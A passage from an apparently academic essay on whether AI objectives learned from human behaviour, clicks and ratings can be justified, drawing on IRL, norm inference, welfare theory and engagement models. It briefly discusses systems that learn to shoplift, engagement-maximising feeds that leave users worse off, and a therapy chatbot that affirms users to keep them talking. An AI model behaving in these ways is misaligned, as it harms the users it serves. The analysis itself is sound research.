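In a 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of aligning a machine. Mimetic alignment imitates human activity, including preferences and survey answers as well as actions. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to things that are valuable for their own sake, such as honesty, health and fairness. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, and most people cheat a little, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. An anchored machine would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

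A system that imitates people can learn to behave badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and after some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in the same way. Microsoft shut it down.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give an example that distinguishes this problem from mistakes of inference. A simulated shopper can buy a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, or steal it. Buying it brings a reward of 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper is caught. If the probability of being caught is p, stealing brings 60 − 100p on average. Ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, this is more than buying brings whenever p is below 0.3, and an IRL system that learned from this shopper would learn to shoplift.

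Even if a system perfectly inferred the objective of a shopper who steals, so that the inferred objective r̂ equalled the shopper's true objective r*, it would still be wrong for the system to pursue it. More data about the same shopper would only help the system infer the thief's objective more accurately.

One remedy is to have systems learn from people who behave well, but designers must first apply an ethical standard to choose those people. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could have created a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. In their view, the choice of a suitable training set ensured the good outcome.

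Leaving things out of the data is also an ethical choice. The Moral Machine website has collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one person or another. The scenarios never mention race, so its designers could say that cars trained on the answers would not inherit racial prejudice. Kim and colleagues reply that the resulting values would be neither an accurate record of the culture nor an ethical standard, since nobody has evaluated the culture's other preferences.

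Both remedies may be sensible. A developer who asks contractors to rate answers for helpfulness, and discards ratings from people who ignore the instructions, will probably get much better data than Tay did. But the justification for using these data then includes the developer's view of good conduct, which someone has to defend.

### Choices that could mean several things

When someone ranks one chatbot reply above another, they may be expressing an ethical conviction, a whim or a wish to conform. They may have misunderstood the replies, or be trying to influence how the chatbot behaves in future. Spizzirri (2026) observes in *The Specification Trap* that the recorded ranking is the same in every case, and concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity, because the ambiguity is between what people chose and what they ought to choose.

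This conclusion combines a factual question with a moral one. The factual question is whether a rater's ranking expresses a whim or a conviction, and more evidence can help to answer it. A whim should often have faded if the developer asks again a week later, and a misunderstanding should disappear once someone explains the options. These tests depend on assumptions about how people think, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot justify. But people make such assumptions about one another all the time, with reasonable success.

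Even if the tests resolve the ambiguity and show that the ranking expresses a firm conviction, that conviction could be wrong. The argument still needs a premise linking what the ranking expresses to what a system ought to do. Whether the ranking expresses a conviction or a whim affects how plausible that premise is, because it is easier to defend the claim that a system ought to respect people's settled convictions than the claim that it ought to act on their whims. A reward model that treats all rankings alike cannot distinguish the two.

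### Norms that a reward function may miss

Arnold and colleagues also argue that learned rewards have the wrong form to represent ethics. When people judge an action, they consider what the agent intended, its reasons, the norms that applied and what it would have done in other circumstances. Similar actions can have different explanations. People can also satisfy the same norm in different ways, as when one person responds to someone in pain by calling a nurse and another rushes over to hold their hand. A system that learned only to reproduce the behaviour might choose the right action without representing the reasons for it, which would make it hard to correct or to trust in unfamiliar situations.

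They support the argument with a small proof about timing. Their example is abstract, but it has the same structure as a robot that carries meals along a corridor from a kitchen to a bedroom and then returns for the next. In the corridor, the robot should head for the bedroom if it has just left the kitchen, and for the kitchen if it has just left the bedroom. In standard IRL, a reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. For any reward of this kind, at least one optimal policy does the same thing every time the robot is in the corridor, so the reward cannot single out the correct behaviour. A robot that always headed for the bedroom would match a correct demonstration on only half the visits to the corridor and, left to itself, would never return to the kitchen.

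A companion paper, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018), compares IRL with norm inference, which searches for a rule, rather than a reward, that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". The search favours short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a randomly acting agent would. Once the system has a rule, it tracks the history relevant to that rule.

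They tested IRL on a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient had a 10% chance of consenting to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. The robot was supposed to provide care only if the most recent signal was consent. In each of 500 trials, the IRL algorithm learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps, which is about as bad as deciding by coin toss.

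Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the robot's failure to its lack of memory, but their description of the task suggests that the cause was the kind of reward it could learn. The robot's state records whether it gave care on the previous step. Using only the current state, it could therefore follow every signal by starting care when the patient consents, stopping when the patient withdraws consent, and otherwise repeating its last action. The algorithm seems to have missed this policy because the rewards it could learn depended on the state alone, not on the combination of state and action. In this simulation the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so any such reward favours the same action in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

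The experiment is therefore weak evidence against IRL in general, but the corridor argument doesn't depend on it. Defenders of IRL would say that the designer should add the missing history to the state, such as where the robot came from. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers won't know in advance which parts of the history matter, because knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. If designers recorded everything, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had seen. They accept that another method, perhaps a recurrent neural network, could learn what to remember along with the reward, though the result would be harder to interpret.

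They did not run norm inference on the care task. They argue that it could find the rule in principle, but the search would take a long time. Instead, they ran it on agents that only maximised random rewards on a 16-square grid. In many of the 50 trials, the policy it produced earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator's. This is encouraging, but it isn't a direct comparison on a task that involves a moral norm.

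Even if norm inference succeeded completely, it would answer only the objection about form. A rule inferred from what people do still only describes what they do. Applied to a town that practised segregation, norm inference could produce an accurate, readable statement of segregation. One advantage of a readable rule is that someone can notice that it is wrong.

### Supplying a better bridge premise

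A developer can accept all this and still use behaviour in a more limited role. Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which ethical principles come from argument, and data help only to apply them. One principle requires that an agent can rationally believe its reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because they want it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and the thief would no longer get away with it.

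They then consider a driver who pushes into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places, drivers expect this and make room. Everyone there already does it and the traffic keeps moving, so the driver passes the test. In other places, drivers consider it wrong and don't make room. A car could learn from observation which kind of place it was in. Local opinion would be one of the facts to which the principle applies, but it would not decide what is right.

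For a learned objective, the corresponding premise might be that a system ought to make people better off, and that their choices are evidence of what does so. Kim and colleagues (2018) similarly allow that if people generally prefer a state of affairs, one might infer that it creates more utility for them, though they call this inference "hardly foolproof". The premise that a system ought to make people better off is far more plausible than the claim that machines should copy us, because it does not require anyone to approve of cheating or prejudice.

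An argument with an explicit bridge premise can still be bad. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to build a voting system for self-driving cars. As Kim and colleagues reconstruct the argument, people rank the options, each option earns points according to its rank, and the option with the most points is the right thing to do. The argument is valid, but its last premise is doubtful. A majority may be entitled to settle some questions, but its vote does not make the answer right. Kim and colleagues point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote.

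A hand-written objective also needs a bridge premise. An engineer who rewards a robot for clearing a table assumes that the robot ought to clear it, and facts about the table cannot establish that. The is–ought gap therefore gives no reason to prefer hand-written objectives to learned ones. Gabriel finds the same need in every indirect method of giving machines values. If a machine learns from a moral expert, someone must identify the expert. If it learns from a large dataset, someone must decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths and fanatics. If developers let simulated agents evolve and keep the most moral ones, they need a standard for judging which agents those are.

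### Moral judgements as evidence

Developers could also ask people what is right, instead of watching what they do. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics, just as observations are the data of science. Anderson and Anderson followed this idea when they trained a program to infer a general principle from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases.

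Kim and colleagues consider this one of the better attempts to avoid the fallacy, but they object that we cannot tell whether the experts are reliable without already knowing which principles are valid. If we do know, we can give the machine those principles and leave out the experts. They add that ethicists often disagree, that irrelevant features of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions do not differ much from anyone else's.

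The evidence that people's moral judgements conflict and are swayed by irrelevant influences is a good reason for caution. But the demand for independent principles is too strict, because nobody can verify eyesight without relying on observation at some point, and we still have good grounds for trusting it in daylight. We can partly check moral judgements too, by asking whether they remain stable after reflection, whether informed people converge on them and whether they fit with other judgements. Kim and colleagues rely on such judgements themselves when they reject "on its face" the premise that machines should reflect observed values. They cite cheating, slavery and racism, and expect readers to agree that these are wrong.

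Considered judgements can therefore count as evidence of what is right. Most learned objectives are based on much less considered responses, such as clicks, likes or quick comparisons of two replies, so a defence of Ross's method would not extend to them.

### Whether there is a gap

Some philosophers think facts can sometimes entail a normative conclusion. A. N. Prior gave examples in 1960. One starts from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders deserve to be shot, because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true. The premise is factual, and the conclusion seems to be normative.

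Singer's principle includes the word "relevantly" to deal with such cases. Anyone who accepts the premise about tea learns nothing from the conclusion about how to treat New Zealanders. Similarly, a developer who knows that users clicked on a video could validly conclude that either they clicked on it or the system ought to show it to everyone, but this would not help the developer decide what to show.

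John Searle's 1964 counterexample depends on the meaning of "promise". Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", and Searle infers that Jones ought to pay. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* compares such arguments to inferring "Fritz has no wife" from "Fritz is a bachelor", which is valid only once we add the definition of "bachelor". Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, note that Searle's inference holds only if other things are equal. Jones would owe nothing if he were acting in a play, for example. Even if Searle is right about promises, preferring one reply to another is not a promise, and nothing in the meaning of "prefer" obliges a machine to act on that preference.

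Magnus and Mandle argue that people can use ampliative inferences to reason from facts to values, as scientists do to make predictions. In these inferences, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Scientists rightly make predictions from past observations, even though those observations entail nothing about the future. Someone who says that we ought to have a picnic because the weather is gorgeous may be relying on an unstated normative premise, or on a rule of inference that connects good weather with picnics. Magnus and Mandle consider the choice between these descriptions a practical matter. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* similarly argues that the gap does not prevent non-moral beliefs from justifying moral ones.

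This does not make every such inference good. Magnus and Mandle borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which scientists infer the melting point of all bismuth from one sample but do not do the same with wax, because bismuth is an element and wax is a variable mixture. Inferences from choice to benefit may also be sound in one area and unsound in another. What people order for dinner is probably a better guide to what is good for them than how often they buy cigarettes, and a developer who uses the same rule for both needs to explain why.

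### Moving the gap, and the specification trap

Spizzirri considers the proposal that developers should assume a normative framework and use data to fill in its details. Assistance games, in which a machine tries to learn and serve a person's unknown objective, do this by assuming that the person has a utility function, which scores every outcome on a single scale. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap between facts and values, because the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment that looks like a modelling choice.

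The assumption does need a defence, but so does the bridge premise in any argument from facts to a normative conclusion. Adding the premise makes the inference valid and gives people a claim they can examine and reject. If that claim is true, the argument succeeds. Spizzirri therefore has to show that the framework is false, and relies on value pluralism to do so.

Value pluralism, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended it, holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, there are no correct relative weights for them, and a utility function, which ranks every outcome against every other, would misrepresent what people value. A developer could score each value separately, but Spizzirri points out that the system must eventually act. It would then have to weigh the values anyway, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time.

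Suppose a social network's moderation policy scores 3 for free expression and 3 for safety. Policy A would score 6 and 4, and policy B would score 4 and 6. If the two values have no common measure, neither A nor B is the best policy, so regret has no clear meaning. But both are better than the current policy on both values, so a system that chose between them by tossing a coin would still improve on it. Pluralism is therefore a serious objection to claims about the best outcome, but a much weaker one to the claim that people will be better off than they are now. Pluralism matters most when every available change makes something important worse.

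Pluralism is one of three parts of the problem Spizzirri calls the specification trap. The others are the is–ought gap and the extended frame problem. The extended frame problem is that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly with the new situations that AI creates. For instance, a developer might define consent as explicit approval, but users might then approve almost anything because the assistant has cultivated their trust. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. Richer behavioural data might help with the is–ought gap, but those data contain conflicts between values that have no common measure. Keeping several objectives might help with pluralism, but their meanings change as the system operates.

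According to Spizzirri, developers fall into the trap when they fix a specification and stop revising it in response to what it governs. Regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. The alternative would be an "open specification", in which a system continually revises its values and concepts through contact with human moral practice. But this proposal also needs a bridge premise, that taking part in human moral practice tends to improve a system's values, even though that practice has sometimes endorsed slavery. Spizzirri admits that nothing can solve the is–ought gap in the philosophical sense, and that open specification may be a placeholder for a solution.

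The case for the trap is also not a proof. Spizzirri says that it covers the known remedies but does not rule out undiscovered ones. The argument concerns alignment that stays robust as systems become more capable and autonomous, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited, monitored tools. Spizzirri grants that RLHF and similar methods make systems more helpful, less harmful and more honest. Someone could accept most of the argument and still expect many learned objectives to do some good.

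### From proof to expectation

Because of the is–ought gap, learned objectives cannot be defended by claiming that the data entail what a system ought to do. It can still be argued that people will probably benefit, but the argument needs a true premise linking facts to what is good for people, and data that are reliable evidence of the facts that premise makes relevant.

Suppose the premise is that a system ought to give people whichever of two options is better for them, and a developer has no initial reason to favour either. If people choose the better option 80% of the time in such cases, then seeing someone choose A makes it 80% likely that A is better. At 50% the choice is no evidence, and below 50% it is evidence for the other option, as with the negative β in the cake example.

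Asking more people helps only with some errors. If a thousand people err independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if the same misleading label fools most people, the majority will be wrong however many the developer asks. By Goodhart's law, how often people choose correctly may also change once a system optimises for their choices.

The developer cannot infer this percentage from records of choices, just as β could not be inferred from them. To estimate it, the developer has to compare what people chose with how their lives went afterwards, which requires a view about what makes a life go well.

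## When satisfying a preference makes someone better off

Suppose a developer has inferred exactly what someone prefers, and a system provides it. If desire theorists are right about welfare, the person is better off by definition. On another view, preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone, and the developer has to ask when that evidence is reliable.

### Preferences as welfare and preferences as evidence

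The simplest version of the first theory counts whatever preferences people have. It implies that someone who drinks contaminated water, believing it is clean, benefits from getting the drink they wanted. Most philosophers and welfare economists seriously doubt this version, according to Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025).

The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting only what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. A person who unknowingly picks up a glass of poison, for example, would choose another glass if they knew what was in it. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This exclusion is easier to defend as a limit on what others should help with than as a claim about welfare, since a spiteful person may well enjoy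 a rival's failure.

Requiring full information can give strange results. A student who knew all of chemistry would not want to read an introductory textbook, but the actual student would benefit from reading one. Defenders of the standard therefore ask what the informed student would want for the uninformed one. Critics doubt that someone so different would be a good judge. Fumagalli prefers a middle position, in which the preferences that count are those people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, even if some ignorance and inconsistency remain.

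Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. One reason is that people care about more than themselves. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if news of torture makes you feel sick, so that helping to stop it also relieves your own distress. You act from commitment if the news leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them, so their choice is not evidence that they will benefit, though it may still be right to help them.

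Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson defend a weaker claim, that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will do so. A developer can accept this without deciding what welfare is. Sarch (2015) objects that nobody has yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. A developer can use Hausman and McPherson's conditions to work out where to expect people to choose well, but not to estimate how often they do.

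The dispute between the two views matters less in practice than it might seem. Both Fumagalli and Hausman would want to know whether people understood their options. They differ mainly over informed preferences that have little to do with the person's own life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never sees him again or learns of it. It is odd to say that the recovery made Parfit's life better. Fumagalli replies that most cases are not like this, and that is probably true of most of what people ask a chatbot or a video feed for.

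### What the conditions require of clicks and ratings

On the evidential view, a person's preference is good evidence of what makes them better off when they are informed, choosing for their own benefit, competent to judge and not giving in to temptation. A dataset of clicks or ratings can fail any of these conditions, and each failure leaves different signs in the data.

People choose a video by its title and thumbnail, so their click is informed only if these describe the video accurately. When they don't, many viewers leave within seconds, so a developer can look for videos with many clicks and short viewing times. People rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, but they may not find out that a confident answer about tax is wrong until they get their tax bill. The developer could check the facts in a sample of replies, show raters the results and see how many change their ratings. According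 to Fumagalli, economists use similar checks, such as asking factual questions to test whether people have understood a choice, or tracking their eyes to see whether they looked at all the options.

Much of the data for RLHF fails the self-interest condition by design. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, paid contractors to rank answers that other people would use. The rankings may still be good evidence of what helps users, but only if the contractors understand users' interests. Users' own clicks can also fail the condition, as when someone reads a harrowing report on a famine because they feel they ought to know about it. That click looks the same as one made for pleasure, so to detect the difference a developer would have to ask users which item they would choose and which would be better for them, and see how often the answers differ.

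Someone can be informed and self-interested and still misjudge what benefits them. A student who compares two explanations may prefer the one that feels easier and learn less from it. To find out whether higher-rated explanations teach more, a developer needs an outcome that does not depend on the rating, such as a test a month later. If the students who received the higher-rated explanations do no better, the ratings are a poor guide to learning. Many products have no obvious equivalent of the test, and choosing one means taking a position on what is good for their users.

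Temptation can be detected when people's choices vary with their state. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than when they chose after lunch. A developer could check whether people choose different videos when they are tired, or spend longer on a site than they had planned. But such variation would not show which choices to trust. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of day is a poor reason to choose a different snack for next week, but point out that this doesn't settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

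### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge welfare from choices that are inconsistent. With the refinement they suggest, the method has three steps:

1. Separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but have no bearing on welfare, such as where a cafeteria displays its cakes.
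2. Count option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.
3. Discard choices made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intended, and apply the second step to the rest.

Suppose someone always picks a documentary over short clips at 8 p.m. and always picks the clips at 1 a.m. The second step can't determine which is better for them. The documentary is better if the developer discards the 1 a.m. choices because tiredness weakens self-control, but the clips are better if the developer discards the 8 p.m. choices because the user was distracted by cooking dinner. The result therefore depends mostly on the third step, which requires evidence about impairment that the choices do not contain.

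One strength of the method is that it can leave some comparisons undecided. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. The mug was the same, and neither group was obviously impaired. If one person's valuations in the two situations matched these medians, the method would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. This would be enough for a cautious system, which could make only the changes that all the credible choices favour.

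Applied literally to a log of clicks, the method would usually yield few conclusions about which option is better for a user. A user who chose the documentary 999 times and the clips once does not meet the condition of "never" choosing the clips, so the developer would have to justify discarding the exception or relax the rule. Fumagalli cites Bernheim's own admission that the method may not distinguish between many options where inconsistent choices are widespread.

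### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have revealed without errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. They also argue that nobody has explained how this inner agent would reason its way to consistent preferences.

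"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" compares Joe, an ordinary man who tends to choose whichever food a cafeteria displays most prominently, with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to all published information. SuperReasoner may still care where the cream cake is, because Joe makes no error of logic when a visible cake appeals to him more. If SuperReasoner's choices also vary with the display, correcting Joe's reasoning will not reveal a single true preference.

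Requiring preferences to be consistent doesn't settle which ones make someone better off when satisfied. In a version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination but does not specify which of the two preferences to change.

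Correcting someone's choice is sometimes uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, customers who pick a more expensive tariff have almost certainly made a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept this because prices rank the tariffs objectively, but they see no such ranking of apples and Mars bars.

Defenders of purification deny that it requires an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. Fumagalli adds that an economist can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without assuming anything about the psychological process behind them. He also points out that Bernheim does not claim that error-free choices reveal hidden,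 consistent preferences. Bernheim thinks that people often weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose.

Infante and colleagues' objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, because their method leaves some options unranked, than against anyone who claims to have recovered a complete set of true preferences. Most learned objectives are closer to the second case. A reward model scores every reply, so it ranks any two replies even when the person has no settled preference between them.

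### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

Users' temptations can mislead even a platform that aims only to help them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

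In their model, a user looks at a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has a reflective side ("system 2"), whose preferences the model treats as the user's real ones, and an impulsive side ("system 1"), which reacts only to the current item. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
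- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side remains interested.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, the user sees 1 + q + q² + … items on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − q). Each of these items brings a net benefit of v − W. When the interest ends, the user would like to leave, but with probability p the last item leads to another, which may lead to another in turn. This adds p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p), further items, each of which costs the user W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

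engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side decides whether to open the platform. It can predict the average session, so if utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants to see five items on average. The platform then makes its content more moreish without changing anything else.

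| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises to 0.9, engagement nearly triples while utility falls by 90%. At 0.92 the average session would do more harm than good, so the user quits. A platform that treated long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

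At p = 0.9 the user is much worse off than with the original content, but still slightly better off than without the platform. Users in this model correctly foresee how long they will stay, so the platform can never make them worse off on average than staying away would. Someone who expected to see 6 items but saw 20 would not have this protection.

Engagement and utility can also rise together. If p is zero, utility is the number of items multiplied by (v − W), so longer sessions make users happier as long as the content keeps its value. For instance, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session to 10 items and utility to 20. Raising p from 0 to 5/6 would also double the session to 10 items, but would halve utility to 5. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these changes has happened.

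Often the same change makes content both more valuable and more moreish. Suppose v = 3 + p and the other numbers stay the same. As p rises from zero, engagement and utility at first grow together. Utility peaks at about 11.5, when the average session is just over 6 items, and then falls to zero as sessions approach 20. An early experiment could correctly find that engagement and utility rise together, but that finding would not hold for later changes.

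More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the content with the highest utility, there are two possible reasons. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective side's interest for longer while being worth less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos teaches what one short video could. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, users lose little utility when engagement is maximised. For example, if moreishness (p) is never above 0.05, value per item (v) is always between 2.9 and 3.1, and a session with the best content lasts about five items, their bound shows that users lose at most about 1.2, out of a utility of roughly 10.

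A platform can test whether it is in this favourable position. If users say in a survey that they wanted to see five items but they saw nine, the four unwanted items imply that p is 0.8. The platform can also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to decide how far to trust engagement. Minimising only unwanted time would be a mistake, because someone who never opens the platform has no unwanted time. In a later audit of Twitter, researchers made the same kind of comparison between what users engage with and what they say they want, but for single posts.

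In this model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps coming back probably benefits. That would make return visits better evidence of benefit than session length, and would partly support Meta's interest in whether new users returned in the second week. But this holds only if people open the platform deliberately, and many open it out of habit.

Infante and colleagues' objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because the model contains a rational inner agent and lets that agent decide what is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they take the perspective of the long-run self, much as Evans and colleagues did when they treated Alice's discounting as a bias. A critic who thinks the reflective side is too strict would dispute what counts as utility, but the platform still could not measure utility from session length.

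Users might be able to protect themselves by refusing content that they will regret. Shirali (2025) studies this in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, using a related model in which a user's reflective side decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive side determines for how long. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a worthwhile one for four. The user has to refuse the tempting item more than 60% of the time before an algorithm that maximises engagement gains more by offering the worthwhile one. Each refusal gives up the small reward the tempting item would have brought, so the strategy benefits only users who plan far enough ahead. The others end up adapting to the algorithm. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users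 have to plan.

One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming whatever they say, which may delay their progress. Better signals would help a user who recognises this and wants it to stop, but not one who believes the affirmation is doing them good.

### Standards for roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to stop treating preferences as the target. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. But a person's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear which ones a general assistant should match. The researchers also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the resulting ranking misses what the person was trying to achieve.

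In their view, a system should instead meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and the people with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and other systems would have standards of their own. Having different standards for different systems is meant to promote mutual benefit and limit harm, even though people's values diverge.

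A student using a tutoring program the night before a deadline may sincerely prefer to receive a finished essay. A program designed to match preferences would write it, while one designed to meet the standard of a good tutor would help the student plan it. To build the second kind, the developer could still collect ratings, but would ask whether a reply helped the student understand the subject rather than which reply the student liked more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for confusing judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. For example, someone who rates a reply as more honest has not said that they would rather receive it.

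Developers who tell contractors to rank replies by helpfulness have already chosen a standard for the role of an assistant. The proposal would make that choice explicit and open to negotiation.

Role standards are probably a better guide than clicks where people know what a role is for, as they do with tutors and doctors. But meeting a role's standards, like satisfying a preference, doesn't always make people better off. A system could be an excellent debt collector by the agreed standards of the job without benefiting the people it contacts. People also have to judge whether a reply meets the standard, and they may be as badly informed about its honesty as about its usefulness. Using role standards therefore replaces the assumption that people know what is good for them with the assumptions that the standards serve the people they affect and that evaluators can recognise when a system meets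 them.

### Reasons to keep relying on preferences

The most familiar argument for acting on people's preferences is that doing so respects their autonomy. An adult who understands the risks of motorcycling is entitled to ride, and a system that refused to help her find a motorbike would be overstepping. This is a good reason to act on her preference, but it doesn't imply that she will be better off. Autonomy supports that further claim only if running one's own life is itself part of a good life, as some objective-goods theories hold.

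A related worry is paternalism. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child has made no mistake, since the chocolate is pleasant, but the parent overrules the child for its own good. Behavioural economists hope to avoid treating people this way by correcting only what people would themselves recognise as errors. If they cannot do that without assuming an inner rational agent, a developer who ignores a user's late-night choices is acting more like the parent.

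The developer can't stay neutral by declining to judge. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that a cafeteria has to display its food in some order, and that the order affects what people eat. A feed likewise has to put something first. But the developer can still choose whether to rely on users' judgements or someone else's.

Alternatives to preferences can also only be measured imperfectly. People's reports of how satisfied they are with their lives depend on what they are thinking about at the time, so, as Infante and colleagues note, defining true preferences in terms of happiness would not remove the problem of context. Bernheim also finds serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being directly. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes an objective standard, defining value as a contribution to people's lasting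 capability to flourish, and warns that wants which AI systems have helped to create are poor evidence of welfare. But measuring flourishing in this sense first requires settling whose flourishing counts, which dimensions of it matter, over what period and compared with what.

Preferences are fallible, but that alone is not a good reason to discard them. A click is not necessarily as informative as a considered answer, though, and a developer can use more than one measure. Temptation can distort clicks, and passing moods can distort satisfaction surveys. If both measures improve, along with a later outcome such as a test result, it is less likely that all three are misleading in the same direction.

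Developers can also let users decide in advance how much to trust their own impulses, as some platforms do by allowing people to add break reminders to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little value and little moreishness, and show that mixing items averages their properties. Suppose one item in ten is a break with v = 0 and p = 0, and q stays at 0.8. For the user in the table whose feed has p = 0.9, average sessions fall from 14 items to about 9, while utility rises from 1 to about 4.2. For the user whose feed has p = 0, the breaks only reduce utility, from 10 to 8.5. A platform that can't tell these users apart could let them choose the setting. They would need to know roughly how hard they find it to stop, but the platform would not have to decide which of their preferences are the real ones.

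## Measured effects of systems trained on engagement and approval

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement can rise while users fare worse, but only measurement can establish whether this happens on real platforms. Researchers need to know which signal the developer optimised, such as time on a site or thumbs-up ratings, and to measure separately how people fared, because a system judged only by its own training signal will nearly always look successful.

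Several of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), which express a change relative to how much answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SD moves the average case from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, while 0.05 SD moves it only to the 52nd.

### What Twitter's ranking added

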